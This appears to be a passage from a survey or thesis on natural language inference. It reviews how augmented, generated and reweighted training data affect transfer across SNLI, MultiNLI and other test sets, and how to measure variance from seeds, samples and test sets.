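Inoculation needs a ready-made challenge set, but software can fill some gaps in the training data. *Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2020) used a large hand-written grammar of English to turn ordinary SNLI and MultiNLI sentences into rarer forms. For example, "Alice saw Bob" can become "It is Alice who saw Bob". A parser first converts a sentence into a formal description of its structure and meaning. A rule then changes one feature of the description, such as the tense, and the grammar generates every sentence that fits the result. The language model GPT-2 picks the most natural-sounding one.

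Other rules determine the new label. If the premise says only that Alice *may* be driving a car, it no longer contradicts a hypothesis that she is playing the piano, so the pair becomes neutral. A pair also becomes neutral if one sentence is about the future and the other about the past. The grammar could handle both sentences in only about a fifth of the pairs.

Li and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on MultiNLI, with and without the transformed pairs:

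| Pattern in the test pairs | Trained on MultiNLI | Trained on MultiNLI plus transformed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Future premise, past hypothesis | 5.4% | 99.1% |
| Premise with "may" | 15.1% | 99.1% |
| Past premise, future hypothesis | 42.0% | 99.6% |
| Both sentences of the form "It is Alice who …" | 85.2% | 89.8% |
| Both sentences passive | 91.0% | 91.9% |
| Ordinary MultiNLI pairs | 90.0% | 90.1% |

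The additions did not reduce accuracy on ordinary pairs, and they seem to fill a gap in coverage completely. But rarity alone didn't cause the failures. Among the MultiNLI sentences that the grammar could parse, 0.58% contain "may" and only 0.23% have the form "It is Alice who …", yet the model already handled the rarer form well. Unlike that form, "may" changes the label. A missing pattern therefore does little harm if the model can treat it like a familiar one.

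The near-perfect scores in the first three rows should be discounted somewhat, because every test pair in those rows is neutral. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model could get them all right by learning that "may" means "neutral". When three experts checked a sample of the transformed pairs, they agreed with only 76% of the labels that the rules had changed. For instance, "Alice died" contradicts "Alice will be eating", but the rule about tenses labels the pair differently. A model that matches 99% of such labels has learned the rule rather than what the sentences mean.

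There is some evidence that RoBERTa learned more than single cue words. It never saw passives combined with changed tenses in training, but its accuracy on passive pairs with a future premise and a past hypothesis rose from 6.8% to 94.9%. Li and colleagues didn't train a model on SNLI plus transformed captions and test it on MultiNLI, so their result doesn't show whether filling these gaps helps on another corpus.

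### Editing pairs to change their labels

Counterfactual editing is a way of removing artefacts. A crowd worker changes as few words as possible in an existing pair so that a different label becomes correct. Most of the wording then occurs under more than one label, so a model can't use it to guess the answer.

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested whether models learn more from such pairs. They trained RoBERTa-base on three sets: 8,300 pairs combining SNLI originals with edited versions, 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and the 1,700 originals alone. They ran the training 20 times per set and tested the models on MultiNLI's development data.

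Training on the edited set gave no better results on MultiNLI than training on the ordinary set of the same size, although it gave better results than training on the 1,700 originals alone. On the negation stress test, it gave worse results than either, which is odd because the edited set contains all 1,700 originals. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened the link between negation and contradiction. Inserting a "not" is a quick way to turn an entailment into a contradiction.

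Huang and colleagues also counted the distinct four-word sequences in each set as a rough measure of variety. There were 60,200 in the ordinary pairs, 42,500 in the edited set and 21,500 in the originals. They think the edited set may have beaten the originals because it had twice the variety. But the ordinary set had 42% more sequences than the edited set and did only about as well, which suggests that variety of wording doesn't matter that much.

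### Merging corpora and adding genres

The obvious remedy for a narrow training set is to broaden it. In *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) merged SNLI, MultiNLI, ANLI and DNLI, which together have 1.35 million pairs. Other researchers had built DNLI by automatically converting data from other language tasks. The table shows the scores for the base-size RoBERTa. The last column is the average over four outside tests: the early RTE data, SICK, SciTail and a small diagnostic set.

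| Training data | Pairs | SNLI | MultiNLI mismatched | Outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 549,000 | 91.3% | 79.9% | 54.0 |
| MultiNLI | 393,000 | 84.2% | 87.4% | 62.0 |
| SNLI and MultiNLI | 942,000 | 91.7% | 87.4% | 61.7 |
| SNLI, MultiNLI and DNLI | 1,192,000 | 91.7% | 87.7% | 61.8 |
| All four | 1,355,000 | 91.9% | 87.7% | 63.4 |

Adding MultiNLI to SNLI raises the outside average by nearly eight points, but MultiNLI alone does just as well, so SNLI's 549,000 caption-based pairs add nothing to it. DNLI's 250,000 pairs add nothing either, while ANLI's 163,000 adversarial pairs add more than a point. The content of a corpus evidently matters much more than its size. When Liu, Zheng and colleagues doubled MultiNLI by rewording its hypotheses or swapping premise and hypothesis, BERT's outside average changed by no more than a point.

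Among the outside tests, the SNLI model trailed the MultiNLI model by the most on SciTail, scoring 49.6% against 69.0%. One possible reason is that SNLI lacks SciTail's subject matter, school science. But SciTail also has no contradictions, so any "contradiction" answer is wrong. A model that has learned from captions to treat unrelated sentences as contradictions would do badly there on any topic. On SICK, whose sentences also come from captions, the SNLI model scored two points higher than the MultiNLI model.

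In *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) generated new difficult pairs without trying to cover more genres. They trained RoBERTa-large on MultiNLI, recorded its confidence in the correct label after each pass over the data, and selected as seeds the quarter of the pairs on which this confidence fluctuated most. For each seed pair, they found four others with the same label that the model represented similarly, and had GPT-3 write new pairs in the same pattern. For example, one seed pair contrasts a 5% chance that a part is free of defects with a 95% chance that it has one. From it, GPT-3 produced a premise in which 1% of seats are vacant and a hypothesis in which 99% are occupied.

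For the WANLI corpus, a filter kept the half of the candidate pairs on which RoBERTa's predictions varied most during training, and two crowd workers checked each remaining pair. The finished corpus has 107,885 pairs. MultiNLI is four times as large, but RoBERTa-large did better on all eight outside test sets when trained on WANLI, gaining 11 points on HANS and 9 on ANLI.

These gains are hard to attribute to new genres, because every pattern came from MultiNLI. WANLI would be an awkward choice for contradiction detection, because only 15% of its training pairs are contradictions. It may also suit ordinary pairs badly. In *A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI Models*, Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues (2024) trained T5 on several corpora. The smallest version scored 60.4% on MultiNLI after training on WANLI, compared with 83.4% after training on MultiNLI itself.

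Hosseini and colleagues mainly wanted to cover many kinds of text. They prompted a language model to come up with kinds of text, picked 38 of them by hand, and had the model write premises for each. The 38 include recipes, song lyrics, legal documents, product reviews and phone conversations. Half of the premises are single sentences, and half are paragraphs of about 60 words. A second language model, adapted to the task with MultiNLI's pairs, then wrote a hypothesis and a label for each premise, which gave 684,929 pairs. Three of the researchers labelled 500 of these pairs. Where at least two of them agreed, their majority label matched the model's for 80% of the pairs.

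They tested the result on TRUE, a set of 11 tests of whether a text is consistent with its source. The scores below are the chance, in percent, that a model ranks a random consistent text above a random inconsistent one, so guessing gives 50.

| Training data | T5 small (60 million parameters) | T5 large (770 million) | T5 XXL (11 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 63.5 | 77.8 | 82.8 |
| ANLI | 51.8 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
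| WANLI | 65.2 | 79.7 | 83.7 |
| MultiNLI, ANLI and WANLI | 65.3 | 82.2 | 85.7 |
| Synthetic pairs from 38 domains | 72.1 | 84.7 | 85.8 |

Training on the synthetic data instead of MultiNLI raises scores by 8.6 points for the smallest model and 3.0 for the largest. The synthetic set's larger size doesn't explain the gain, because a sample of it the size of MultiNLI did about as well as the full set. The smaller gain for the largest model fits the earlier finding that better pretraining makes up for part of what a training corpus lacks.

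The gains may have more to do with premise length than with topics. For T5 large, the improvement over training on MultiNLI was 11 and 23 points on two of the tests built from summaries, where the premise is a long document, but only about one point on a test of Wikipedia claims and on a test of dialogue. MultiNLI's premises average 22 words, so it gives models little training on longer texts.

Rodríguez, Perez and Manrique (2025, *ESNLIR*) built a Spanish corpus of 7.3 million training pairs from sources in eight genres, and concluded that more genres help a model generalise. They extracted the pairs automatically. If a sentence starts with *sin embargo* ("however"), for example, it becomes the hypothesis, the sentence before it becomes the premise, and the label is "contrasting". XLM-RoBERTa labelled 67.6% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four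 labels. It scored 73.5% on clinical texts and 59.7% on TED talks, two genres that were not in the training data.

The experiment can't support the conclusion about genres, because Rodríguez and colleagues trained no model on a single genre for comparison. The good clinical score rests on only 196 pairs. Pairs labelled "contrasting" also aren't necessarily contradictory. For example, one premise describes an attempt to close a newspaper and its hypothesis reports that the newspaper survived, and both are true. When students labelled 2,000 of the pairs, their majority label matched the automatic one for fewer than half. Rodríguez and colleagues tested models on the Spanish part of XNLI but left those results for another paper.

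### Spending a fixed budget of 10,000 pairs

Most of these studies add training pairs, which changes the size of the training set as well as its content. Stacey and colleagues avoided this by replacing pairs instead. Each version of their training set has 10,000 pairs, all initially from SNLI. They replaced up to 500 random pairs of each label with the same number of chosen or generated ones, so at most 15% of the set changed and the balance of labels stayed the same. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini five times on each version and averaged the scores. As a control, they swapped in random SNLI pairs, which barely changed the results.

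Four of their methods use only SNLI's own captions and hypotheses.

*Uncertainty sampling* relies on a model already fine-tuned on ordinary SNLI pairs. For each candidate pair, the model gives a probability pₖ to each of the three labels, and the method picks the pairs with the highest entropy,

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ.

Probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1% give an entropy of 0.11. If the model is completely uncertain and gives each label a third, the entropy is 1.10, the highest possible.

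*Difficulty scoring* uses GPT-4o-mini to rate each labelled pair from 1 to 10 before any fine-tuning, then selects the pairs with the highest ratings. *Misclassified sampling* selects pairs that the fine-tuned model got wrong.

*Joined hypotheses* makes longer pairs from SNLI by joining three hypotheses that workers wrote for the same caption. The result is a contradiction if any of the three is a contradiction, neutral if none is a contradiction but at least one is neutral, and an entailment if all three are entailments. Joining the three hypotheses about the dogs in the field would produce a contradiction because of the couch sentence.

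The other four methods use text that a language model wrote about subjects other than photos. One set covers the genres in MultiNLI's training data, and the other three cover genres that occur in none of the test sets. Of these three, the *short and simple* pairs have one-sentence premises and the *long and simple* pairs have four-sentence premises. For the *long and complex* pairs, the prompt also asks for a hypothesis that depends on several parts of the premise. To remove pairs with bad labels, Stacey and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label each pair eight times and kept a pair only if all eight answers agreed.

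They also read 50 pairs from several of the sets, rated their difficulty and checked the labels. The table lists those figures beside the test scores. The five easier test sets are the two halves of MultiNLI, the fact-checking corpus FEVER, SciTail and part of the INLI corpus. The six harder ones include ANLI and WANLI.

| Pairs swapped in | Difficulty (1–10) | Wrong labels | MultiNLI matched | Five easier sets | Six harder sets |
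|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary SNLI) | 3.8 | 4% | 86.9% | 79.6% | 59.6% |
| Misclassified | 5.9 | 54% | 86.9% | 78.6% | 59.4% |
| Joined hypotheses | – | – | 86.6% | 78.9% | 60.8% |
| Rated difficult | 4.4 | 16% | 87.6% | 79.9% | 60.5% |
| Uncertain | 5.3 | 24% | 88.1% | 80.3% | 61.1% |
| Generated, MultiNLI's genres | – | – | 87.8% | 83.2% | 58.9% |
| Generated, short and simple | 3.4 | 4% | 87.9% | 83.3% | 58.8% |
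| Generated, long and simple | – | – | 88.1% | 82.5% | 58.4% |
| Generated, long and complex | 4.5 | 12% | 87.7% | 82.2% | 60.9% |

Training on harder SNLI pairs helps a little on the harder tests. The gain from uncertainty sampling is only 1.5 points, and Stacey and colleagues needed 20 training runs instead of five to show that it was statistically significant. The checker thought more than half of the hardest pairs, the ones the model had got wrong, were mislabeled, which probably explains why training on them didn't help.

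Generated pairs from other genres have the opposite effect, raising the average on the easier sets by 2.6 to 3.7 points. The simple pairs slightly lower the average on the harder sets, and only the long and complex pairs help on both. The same method worked even better for Gemini 2.0 Flash, raising the average by 2.8 points on the harder sets and 2.2 on the easier ones, but it lowered the harder average for Cohere's Command R.

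About half of the gain on the easier sets comes from SciTail, where the short and simple pairs raised GPT-4o-mini from 72.6% to 81.7%, still below its 84.6% before fine-tuning. Across the five easier sets, the model averaged 83.0% before fine-tuning, almost exactly what it reached with the best generated pairs. So the generated data mostly undid damage from training on captions. On the harder sets, no method brought the model back to the 64.8% it scored before fine-tuning.

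### Reweighting the pairs already there

A gain from harder pairs suggests that a corpus contains useful examples that ordinary training doesn't use well. Korakakis and Vlachos (2023), in *Improving the robustness of NLI models with minimax training*, tried to exploit these without adding or removing any data. Their method trains two networks against each other. The learner, f, is an ordinary BERT model. The auxiliary, g, is a tiny network that sees a training pair xᵢ with its label yᵢ and gives it a weight. If ℓ is the learner's loss on a pair, the objective is

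min over f, max over g, of Σ g(xᵢ, yᵢ) · ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

The auxiliary model raises the total loss by putting weight on pairs the learner gets wrong, so the learner has to improve on those pairs to lower it. The learner first trains normally for three passes over the data, which gives it time to pick up the shortcuts. After that, the pairs with a high loss tend to be those where the shortcuts fail. Korakakis and Vlachos add a constant to every weight so that the easy pairs still count.

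For BERT trained on MultiNLI, the method raised accuracy on HANS from 62.6% to 72.8% and lowered it on MultiNLI from 84.4% to 83.6%. For BERT trained on SNLI, it raised accuracy from 70.1% to 75.2% on SciTail and from 58.7% to 61.9% on a set about the roles that people and things play in an event. Accuracy changed by less than a percentage point on the other five test sets, which did not include MultiNLI.

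The training data behind the five-point gain on SciTail still consisted entirely of captions, so part of what looks like missing school science must be something else, perhaps a habit that reweighting weakens. Similar methods can also lower accuracy on some tests. When Liu, Zheng and colleagues gave less weight to MultiNLI pairs that a model could solve by counting shared words, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose by five points, but its average on the four outside tests fell by about one.

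Changing a model's input can also help it on other corpora. In *Improving Generalization by Incorporating Coverage in Natural Language Inference*, Moosavi, Utama and colleagues (2019) gave two older networks an extra number for each hypothesis word, measuring how similar it is to the closest premise word. They call this "coverage", which is unrelated to the range of topics in a corpus. With this addition, the accuracy of one network, ESIM with ELMo trained on MultiNLI, rose from 68.7% to 70.1% on SNLI and from 60.2% to 67.5% on the one-word replacements that Glockner and colleagues wrote. It gained barely a point on SICK, where the labels follow a different rule.

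### Topics or difficulty

The clearest evidence on topics comes from two comparisons that vary the genre and keep much else the same. Stacey and colleagues generated one set of sentence pairs in the genres of MultiNLI's matched test set and another in other genres. Models trained with these sets scored 87.8% and 87.9%, respectively, on that test. The pairs in MultiNLI's matched genres helped slightly more on the mismatched half, which contains other genres. If the models had lacked examples of particular topics, pairs on those topics should have helped more.

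Hosseini and colleagues' data allow a similar check. The 490 pairs that they labelled by hand come from their 38 domains, most of which MultiNLI doesn't cover. Yet T5 models trained on MultiNLI did nearly as well on them as models trained on the 38 domains:

| Model | Trained on MultiNLI | Trained on the 38 domains |
|---|---|---|
| T5 small | 75.3% | 77.1% |
| T5 large | 82.2% | 83.7% |
| T5 XXL | 83.3% | 82.7% |

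With so few pairs, gaps of one or two points could be due to chance. The hypotheses came from a model that had learned to write them from MultiNLI, so the two corpora share a style. When the style is the same, unfamiliar subject matter seems to lower scores very little. ESIM scores equally well on MultiNLI's seen and unseen genres, which is consistent with this.

Training on a single genre may still hurt a model, and the evidence on this point favours the German group. When Stacey and colleagues started from MultiNLI pairs instead of captions, adding generated text no longer improved results on the easier test sets. They conclude that such data helps most when the original corpus covers a single domain. Including some text other than captions seems to matter more than covering the right topics, perhaps because a model trained only on captions applies the patterns it learned from SNLI to all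 text.

Harder training pairs are a separate source of gains. Uncertainty sampling adds no topics beyond those in the captions, but it raised GPT-4o-mini's score on matched MultiNLI by 1.2 points, slightly more than any of the generated sets did. This recovered about a third of the model's 3.8-point transfer loss on MultiNLI. WANLI's gains on HANS and ANLI also come from harder pairs, since its pairs build on patterns already in MultiNLI.

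### Contradictions generated by type

None of these experiments changes the mix of contradiction types while keeping the topics the same. LIT's method comes close, but its label-changing rules turn contradictions into neutral pairs and create no new types of contradiction. WANLI's patterns cover all three labels, not only contradiction. Glockner and colleagues added MultiNLI to SNLI's training pairs, which changed the topics, the writers and the size of the corpus as well as the contradiction types.

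In 2023, Pielka and colleagues generated about 1,400 contradictions that could be used in such an experiment, following the 2008 scheme. They used three methods. For antonyms, numbers and negation, they applied rules to SNLI captions. One rule looks up a word's meaning in WordNet and replaces the word with its opposite, and another changes the number in front of a noun. For the four types that need more than a word swap, they gave GPT-4 the captions with a description and examples of each type. In the third method, they gave the language model only descriptions of the types, and it wrote both sentences and also invented new types.

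| Type | Rules on SNLI captions | GPT-4 on SNLI captions | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 170 | – | – |
| Number | 165 | – | – |
| Negation | 165 | – | – |
| Factive wording | – | 125 | 50 |
| Sentence structure | – | 125 | 50 |
| Lexical contrast | – | 125 | 50 |
| World knowledge | – | 125 | 50 |
| New types | – | – | 225 |

The paper assumes that a corpus that covers most features of contradictions can help smaller models such as BERT, but it reports no trained model. Pielka's dissertation later reported gains, but these could come from the extra pairs as easily as from a better mix of contradiction types.

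Some of the pairs would need repair first. One method turned "He cooked delicious pasta for dinner" into "The pasta cooked him deliciously for dinner". In the example for a new type called "temporal mismatch", a film came out two months ago in the premise, and actors are now filming the sequel in the hypothesis. These sentences don't conflict, because a sequel is a different film.

The first 1,000 of these pairs use SNLI's own captions, so they suit the missing experiment. A researcher could substitute them for 1,000 ordinary contradictions in a training set of 10,000 SNLI pairs, as Stacey and colleagues did with their chosen pairs, and compare the resulting model with one trained on a set that has 1,000 fresh ordinary contradictions instead. Both sets would have the same topics, number of pairs and balance of labels. If the German group is right about contradiction types, the first model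 should find more of XNLI's contradictions, with the greatest improvement on the types that SNLI's workers rarely wrote.

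## Measuring how far results depend on the data chosen

Swapping 1,000 ordinary contradictions for generated ones might change an XNLI score by a point or two, and a change that small can be chance. To recognise a real effect, a researcher has to know how much the score moves for other reasons. One of them is the random seed, the number that starts the software's random number generator. It sets the initial weights of the new classifier layer and the order of the training pairs. Altogether, four choices can move a score, and each needs its own measure:

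| Choice | Measure |
|---|---|
| Training corpus | accuracy of each training corpus on each test set, with the mean and the worst case |
| Sample of pairs from that corpus | standard deviation of accuracy over several samples of the same size |
| Random seed | standard deviation over several runs on the same sample |
| Test set | bootstrap interval over the test pairs |

### A matrix of training and test corpora

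Accuracy drop and transfer loss each compare two cells of a larger table, with training corpora along one side and test sets along the other. The GPT-4o-mini results of Stacey and colleagues fill in such a table for two training corpora, with 10,000 pairs from each:

| Test set | Trained on SNLI | Standard deviation over five runs | Trained on MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 92.5% | 0.1 | 91.4% |
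| MultiNLI matched | 86.9% | 0.5 | 90.7% |
| FEVER | 71.2% | 0.7 | 73.2% |
| SciTail | 72.6% | 3.4 | 85.6% |
| INLI, ordinary pairs | 80.2% | 1.2 | 86.1% |
| INLI, implied entailments | 61.4% | 4.3 | 47.1% |
| WANLI | 60.6% | 0.7 | 65.5% |
| ANLI, round 1 | 66.0% | 0.8 | 68.7% |
| ANLI, round 2 | 58.1% | 1.1 | 56.6% |
| ANLI, round 3 | 55.4% | 0.9 | 52.6% |
| COPA-NLI (causes and effects) | 56.2% | 2.3 | 50.1% |
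| Mean | 69.2% | | 69.8% |
| Worst case | 55.4% | | 47.1% |

The two corpora have similar mean scores, but SNLI's worst score is eight points better. MultiNLI's worst score comes from pairs in which the premise only implies the hypothesis. In one pair, the premise describes whispers following Mrs. Lopez down the street as she throws litter on her overgrown lawn, and the hypothesis is that her neighbours dislike how she neglects the property.

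The mean and the worst case both depend on which test sets go into the table. Without SciTail, the SNLI version has the higher mean, 68.9% against 68.2%. The worst case is only a rough guide when the test sets have different numbers of labels, since guessing gets 50% on COPA-NLI and 33% on MultiNLI. Printing the whole matrix is therefore better than printing either summary alone.

### An interval for the test set

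A test set is itself a sample of the sentences that its writers could have produced. The bootstrap estimates how much that matters. From a test set of n pairs, a program draws n pairs at random, allowing repeats, and computes the accuracy on them. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. For plain accuracy p, the interval reaches about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

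to either side. With an accuracy of 86.5% on XNLI's 5,000 German test pairs, that is about one point.

For XNLI, the program should draw whole premises, each with its three hypotheses, because a model that misreads a premise may get all three pairs wrong. To compare two models on the same test, it should also draw the same pairs for both and record the difference in accuracy each time, so that pairs that are hard for both models mostly cancel out.

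The interval applies only to other sentences of the same kind, so a narrow interval on XNLI does not show how accurate the model would be on annual reports. It also treats the trained model as fixed, so it leaves out variation from the random seed and the training sample.

### Telling a corpus effect from sampling noise

Suppose a researcher compares three training corpora: captions (A), text from ten genres (B), and captions with hypotheses by a different group of writers (C). She draws four samples of 10,000 pairs from each. She trains a model on each sample three times with different seeds, tests every model on the same test set, and averages the three scores for each sample. The figures are invented.

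| Sample | A: captions | B: ten genres | C: captions, other writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.3% | 81.9% | 79.4% |
| 2 | 79.8% | 80.7% | 78.1% |
| 3 | 77.3% | 82.6% | 80.0% |
| 4 | 78.6% | 81.2% | 78.9% |
| Mean | 78.5% | 81.6% | 79.1% |
| Standard deviation | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The uncertainty of a difference between two means, its standard error, is

√(s₁²/4 + s₂²/4) ≈ 0.65 points,

where s₁ and s₂ are the two standard deviations. B beats A by 3.1 points, nearly five standard errors, so that difference is real. C beats A by 0.6 points, less than one standard error, which could easily be chance.

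With only one sample per corpus, she could have concluded the opposite. On sample 3, C beats A by 2.7 points, while on sample 2, B beats A by only 0.9. Using more seeds would not have prevented this mistake. If the three runs on A's sample 3 score 77.2%, 77.4% and 77.3%, they agree closely, but all are more than a point below A's average across samples.

A common rule of thumb gives the number of samples (or runs) needed per corpus to detect a true difference of d points four times out of five:

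n ≈ 16 s²/d².

With a standard deviation of one point, four samples per corpus are enough to detect a two-point difference, but a one-point difference takes sixteen.

### What changes with the random seed

The best evidence on seeds comes from McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, who fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. Every run started from the same pretrained weights and used the same pairs. Only the classifier's initial weights and the order of the pairs differed. They tested all 100 models on MultiNLI's development set and on HANS, the challenge set in which hypotheses reuse the premise's words:

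| Test pairs | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI matched | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" / "The doctors saw the manager" | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| "Unless the senators ran, …" / "The senators ran" | 14% | 70% | 41% |
| "The senators were helped by the managers" / "The senators helped the managers" | 0% | 4% | 1% |

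The BERT model in the original HANS study got every swapped pair wrong. Based on these runs, another seed could have produced a model that got two thirds right with the same MultiNLI score. No run got more than 4% of the passives right, so that failure doesn't depend on the seed.

McCoy and colleagues think that training can reach many solutions that fit MultiNLI equally well. This is plausible because few MultiNLI training pairs contradict the word-overlap rule. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work sorted the 100 models into those that use syntax on HANS and those that treat a sentence as a bag of words, and found that the two groups lie in separate regions of the space of possible weights.

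On MultiNLI, the runs agreed on individual pairs as well as on the overall score. Any two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average, and for 526 of the 9,815 pairs, none of the 100 models gave the official label. Some of those official labels are doubtful. In one pair, the premise states that 58% of a hospital company's beds lie empty, and the hypothesis adds "said the report". The official label is entailment, although the premise mentions no report.

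Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, worked out why some test sets are so unstable. They trained eight models ten times each. Let Cᵢ be 1 if a model gets pair i right and 0 if it doesn't. Over repeated runs, the variance of the accuracy on N pairs is

Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ), with the second sum over all i < j.

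The first term comes from separate pairs flipping between right and wrong, and it shrinks as the test set grows. The second comes from pairs that flip together, and a larger test set of the same kind does not remove it. For the smaller BERT, the square roots of the two terms, in points of accuracy, were:

| Test set | Standard deviation over runs | Pairs flipping separately | Pairs flipping together |
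|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| MultiNLI matched | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| SICK | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| One-word replacements (Glockner and colleagues) | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| HANS | 1.51 | 0.10 | 1.51 |
| Numerical stress test | 3.76 | 0.33 | 3.74 |

On SNLI the covariance is negative, so results vary slightly less between runs than they would if predictions flipped independently. HANS has 30,000 pairs but only 30 templates. When a model's predictions change on a template, they change for most of the 1,000 pairs built from it, so HANS behaves more like a test with 30 questions. A bootstrap over pairs would ignore this dependence and give an interval of only about half a percentage point either way.

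XNLI's pairs are more like MultiNLI's than like HANS's, because people wrote them one premise at a time. A single run on XNLI should therefore be within a point or so of the average run, and the seed can't explain a fall of many points. But the 3.4-point variation on SciTail suggests that results on a human-written test set can also be unstable when it is very different from the training corpus.

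Picking the run that does best on development data is not a reliable remedy. Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy on SNLI and MultiNLI rose and fell together during training (correlations above 0.95), but both correlated only weakly with accuracy on most of the challenge sets. Even within one corpus, the gain from picking the best runs can be tiny. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs of the smaller BERT on a paraphrase task. The 15% that did best on the validation data were only 0.09 points better than average on the test data.

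### Replacing random pairs with other random pairs

The control that Stacey and colleagues ran, which swapped up to 500 random SNLI pairs per label for other random ones, measures what a change of sample does by itself:

| Test sets | Original 10,000 pairs | After random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 92.5% | 92.6% |
| MultiNLI matched | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| Average of the five easier sets | 79.6% | 79.2% |
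| Average of the six harder sets | 59.6% | 59.5% |
| SciTail | 72.6% | 69.6% |

The averages hardly moved, but the SciTail score fell by three points, probably by chance. The standard deviation on SciTail was 3.4 points across the five runs on the original pairs and 2.5 points across the five runs after replacement, so the standard error of the difference is about 1.9 points. The fall is only 1.6 times that. By the rule of thumb, confirming a three-point effect on a test this unstable would take about 20 runs per version.

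The control helps in judging the other results. A generated set of short, simple pairs raised SciTail by nine points, far more than random replacement moved it. The gains from uncertainty sampling, which picks the pairs a model is least sure about, were much smaller, so the number of runs matters more there:

| Gain from uncertainty sampling | 5 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the six harder sets | 1.5 points | 0.9 points |
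| COPA-NLI | 7.5 points | 4.4 points |
| MultiNLI matched | 1.2 points | 0.7 points |

All three gains were smaller with 20 runs than with five. This is common when researchers pick the method with the best early result for a longer test, because that result is usually partly due to luck. With 20 runs, uncertainty sampling recovers about a sixth of the model's 3.8-point transfer loss on MultiNLI, rather than the third estimated from five runs.

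Random replacement is also a mild test of sampling, since at least 85% of the pairs stayed the same. Drawing 10,000 entirely new pairs each time would show how much the choice of sample matters, and the scores would probably vary more.

### Which pairs are easy and which are hard

Two samples of the same size can differ in how hard their pairs are. Swayamdipta and colleagues proposed a way to measure this in 2020, called dataset cartography, which follows a model's predictions on each pair while it trains. If p(e) is the probability that the model gives the correct label of a pair after pass e over the data, and there are E passes, then

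confidence = (1/E) Σ p(e),

variability = √[(1/E) Σ (p(e) − confidence)²].

Here are three invented pairs over five passes:

| Pair | Probability of the correct label after each pass | Confidence | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| Ambiguous | 0.30, 0.80, 0.35, 0.75, 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Hard | 0.10, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

High variability marks pairs on which the model's predictions keep changing during training, and WANLI used such pairs as seeds. Pairs with low confidence and low variability are often mislabeled, but they can also be too difficult.

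Example forgetting is a cruder measure that needs only the predicted labels. A model forgets a pair when it gets the pair right at one point in training and wrong later. The ambiguous pair above goes from 0.80 to 0.35, which counts as one forgetting event if another label then has a higher probability. Pairs the model never gets right can't be forgotten, so researchers have to count them separately. Stacey and colleagues describe a method by Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues (2021) that trains a model further on only the training pairs it misclassified at any point.

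Cosma, Ruseti and colleagues (2024), in *How Hard is this Test Set?*, applied the same idea to test sets. They trained RoBERTa for five passes on the test pairs themselves, purely to record how it learned them, and trained a second copy on the hypotheses alone. Each copy gave four numbers per pair: confidence, variability, the share of passes with the right answer, and the average margin by which the correct label beat its closest rival. A clustering program then sorted the pairs into three groups by these eight numbers. Finally, they tested models that had trained on the ordinary training data:

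| Group | Share of SNLI | RoBERTa on SNLI | Hypothesis only | Share of MultiNLI | RoBERTa on MultiNLI | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 70% | 97% | 82% | 75% | 94% | 67% |
| Ambiguous | 18% | 89% | 46% | 14% | 75% | 43% |
| Hard | 12% | 56% | 38% | 10% | 53% | 39% |

On the hard pairs, the model that reads only hypotheses does little better than guessing, so these pairs contain few of the usual giveaways.

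Cosma and colleagues also read some of the pairs and found that SNLI's easy group includes unrelated sentences labelled "contradiction", such as a woman running in a park and a man cooking at home. RoBERTa learned this pattern and wrongly applied it to neutral pairs, such as girls chatting on a stairwell and girls at school. These errors come from how SNLI was labelled, not from topics missing from its training data.

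The difficulty groups depend on the model used to make them more than Cosma and colleagues' conclusion suggests. They repeated the sorting with DeBERTa and concluded that the difficulty levels hold across models. The hard group did stay the hardest, but RoBERTa scored 54% on the MultiNLI pairs classed as hard from its own training and 75% on those classed as hard from DeBERTa's. With DeBERTa's groups on SNLI, RoBERTa even did better on the ambiguous pairs (98%) than on the easy ones (95%).

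The groups are still useful for seeing what an average hides. Stacey and colleagues used them to score GPT-4o-mini after fine-tuning on SNLI:

| Group | SNLI | MultiNLI matched | MultiNLI, with short and simple generated pairs in the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 97.5% | 91.9% | 93.1% |
| Ambiguous | 89.7% | 80.9% | 77.6% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 59.3% | 64.4% |

The generated pairs raised the overall MultiNLI score by one point, but accuracy rose five points on the hard pairs and fell three on the ambiguous ones. Accuracy also falls from SNLI to MultiNLI at every difficulty level, so the drop isn't confined to a few very hard pairs. The clustering ran separately on each corpus, though, so a hard SNLI pair and a hard MultiNLI pair may not be equally difficult.

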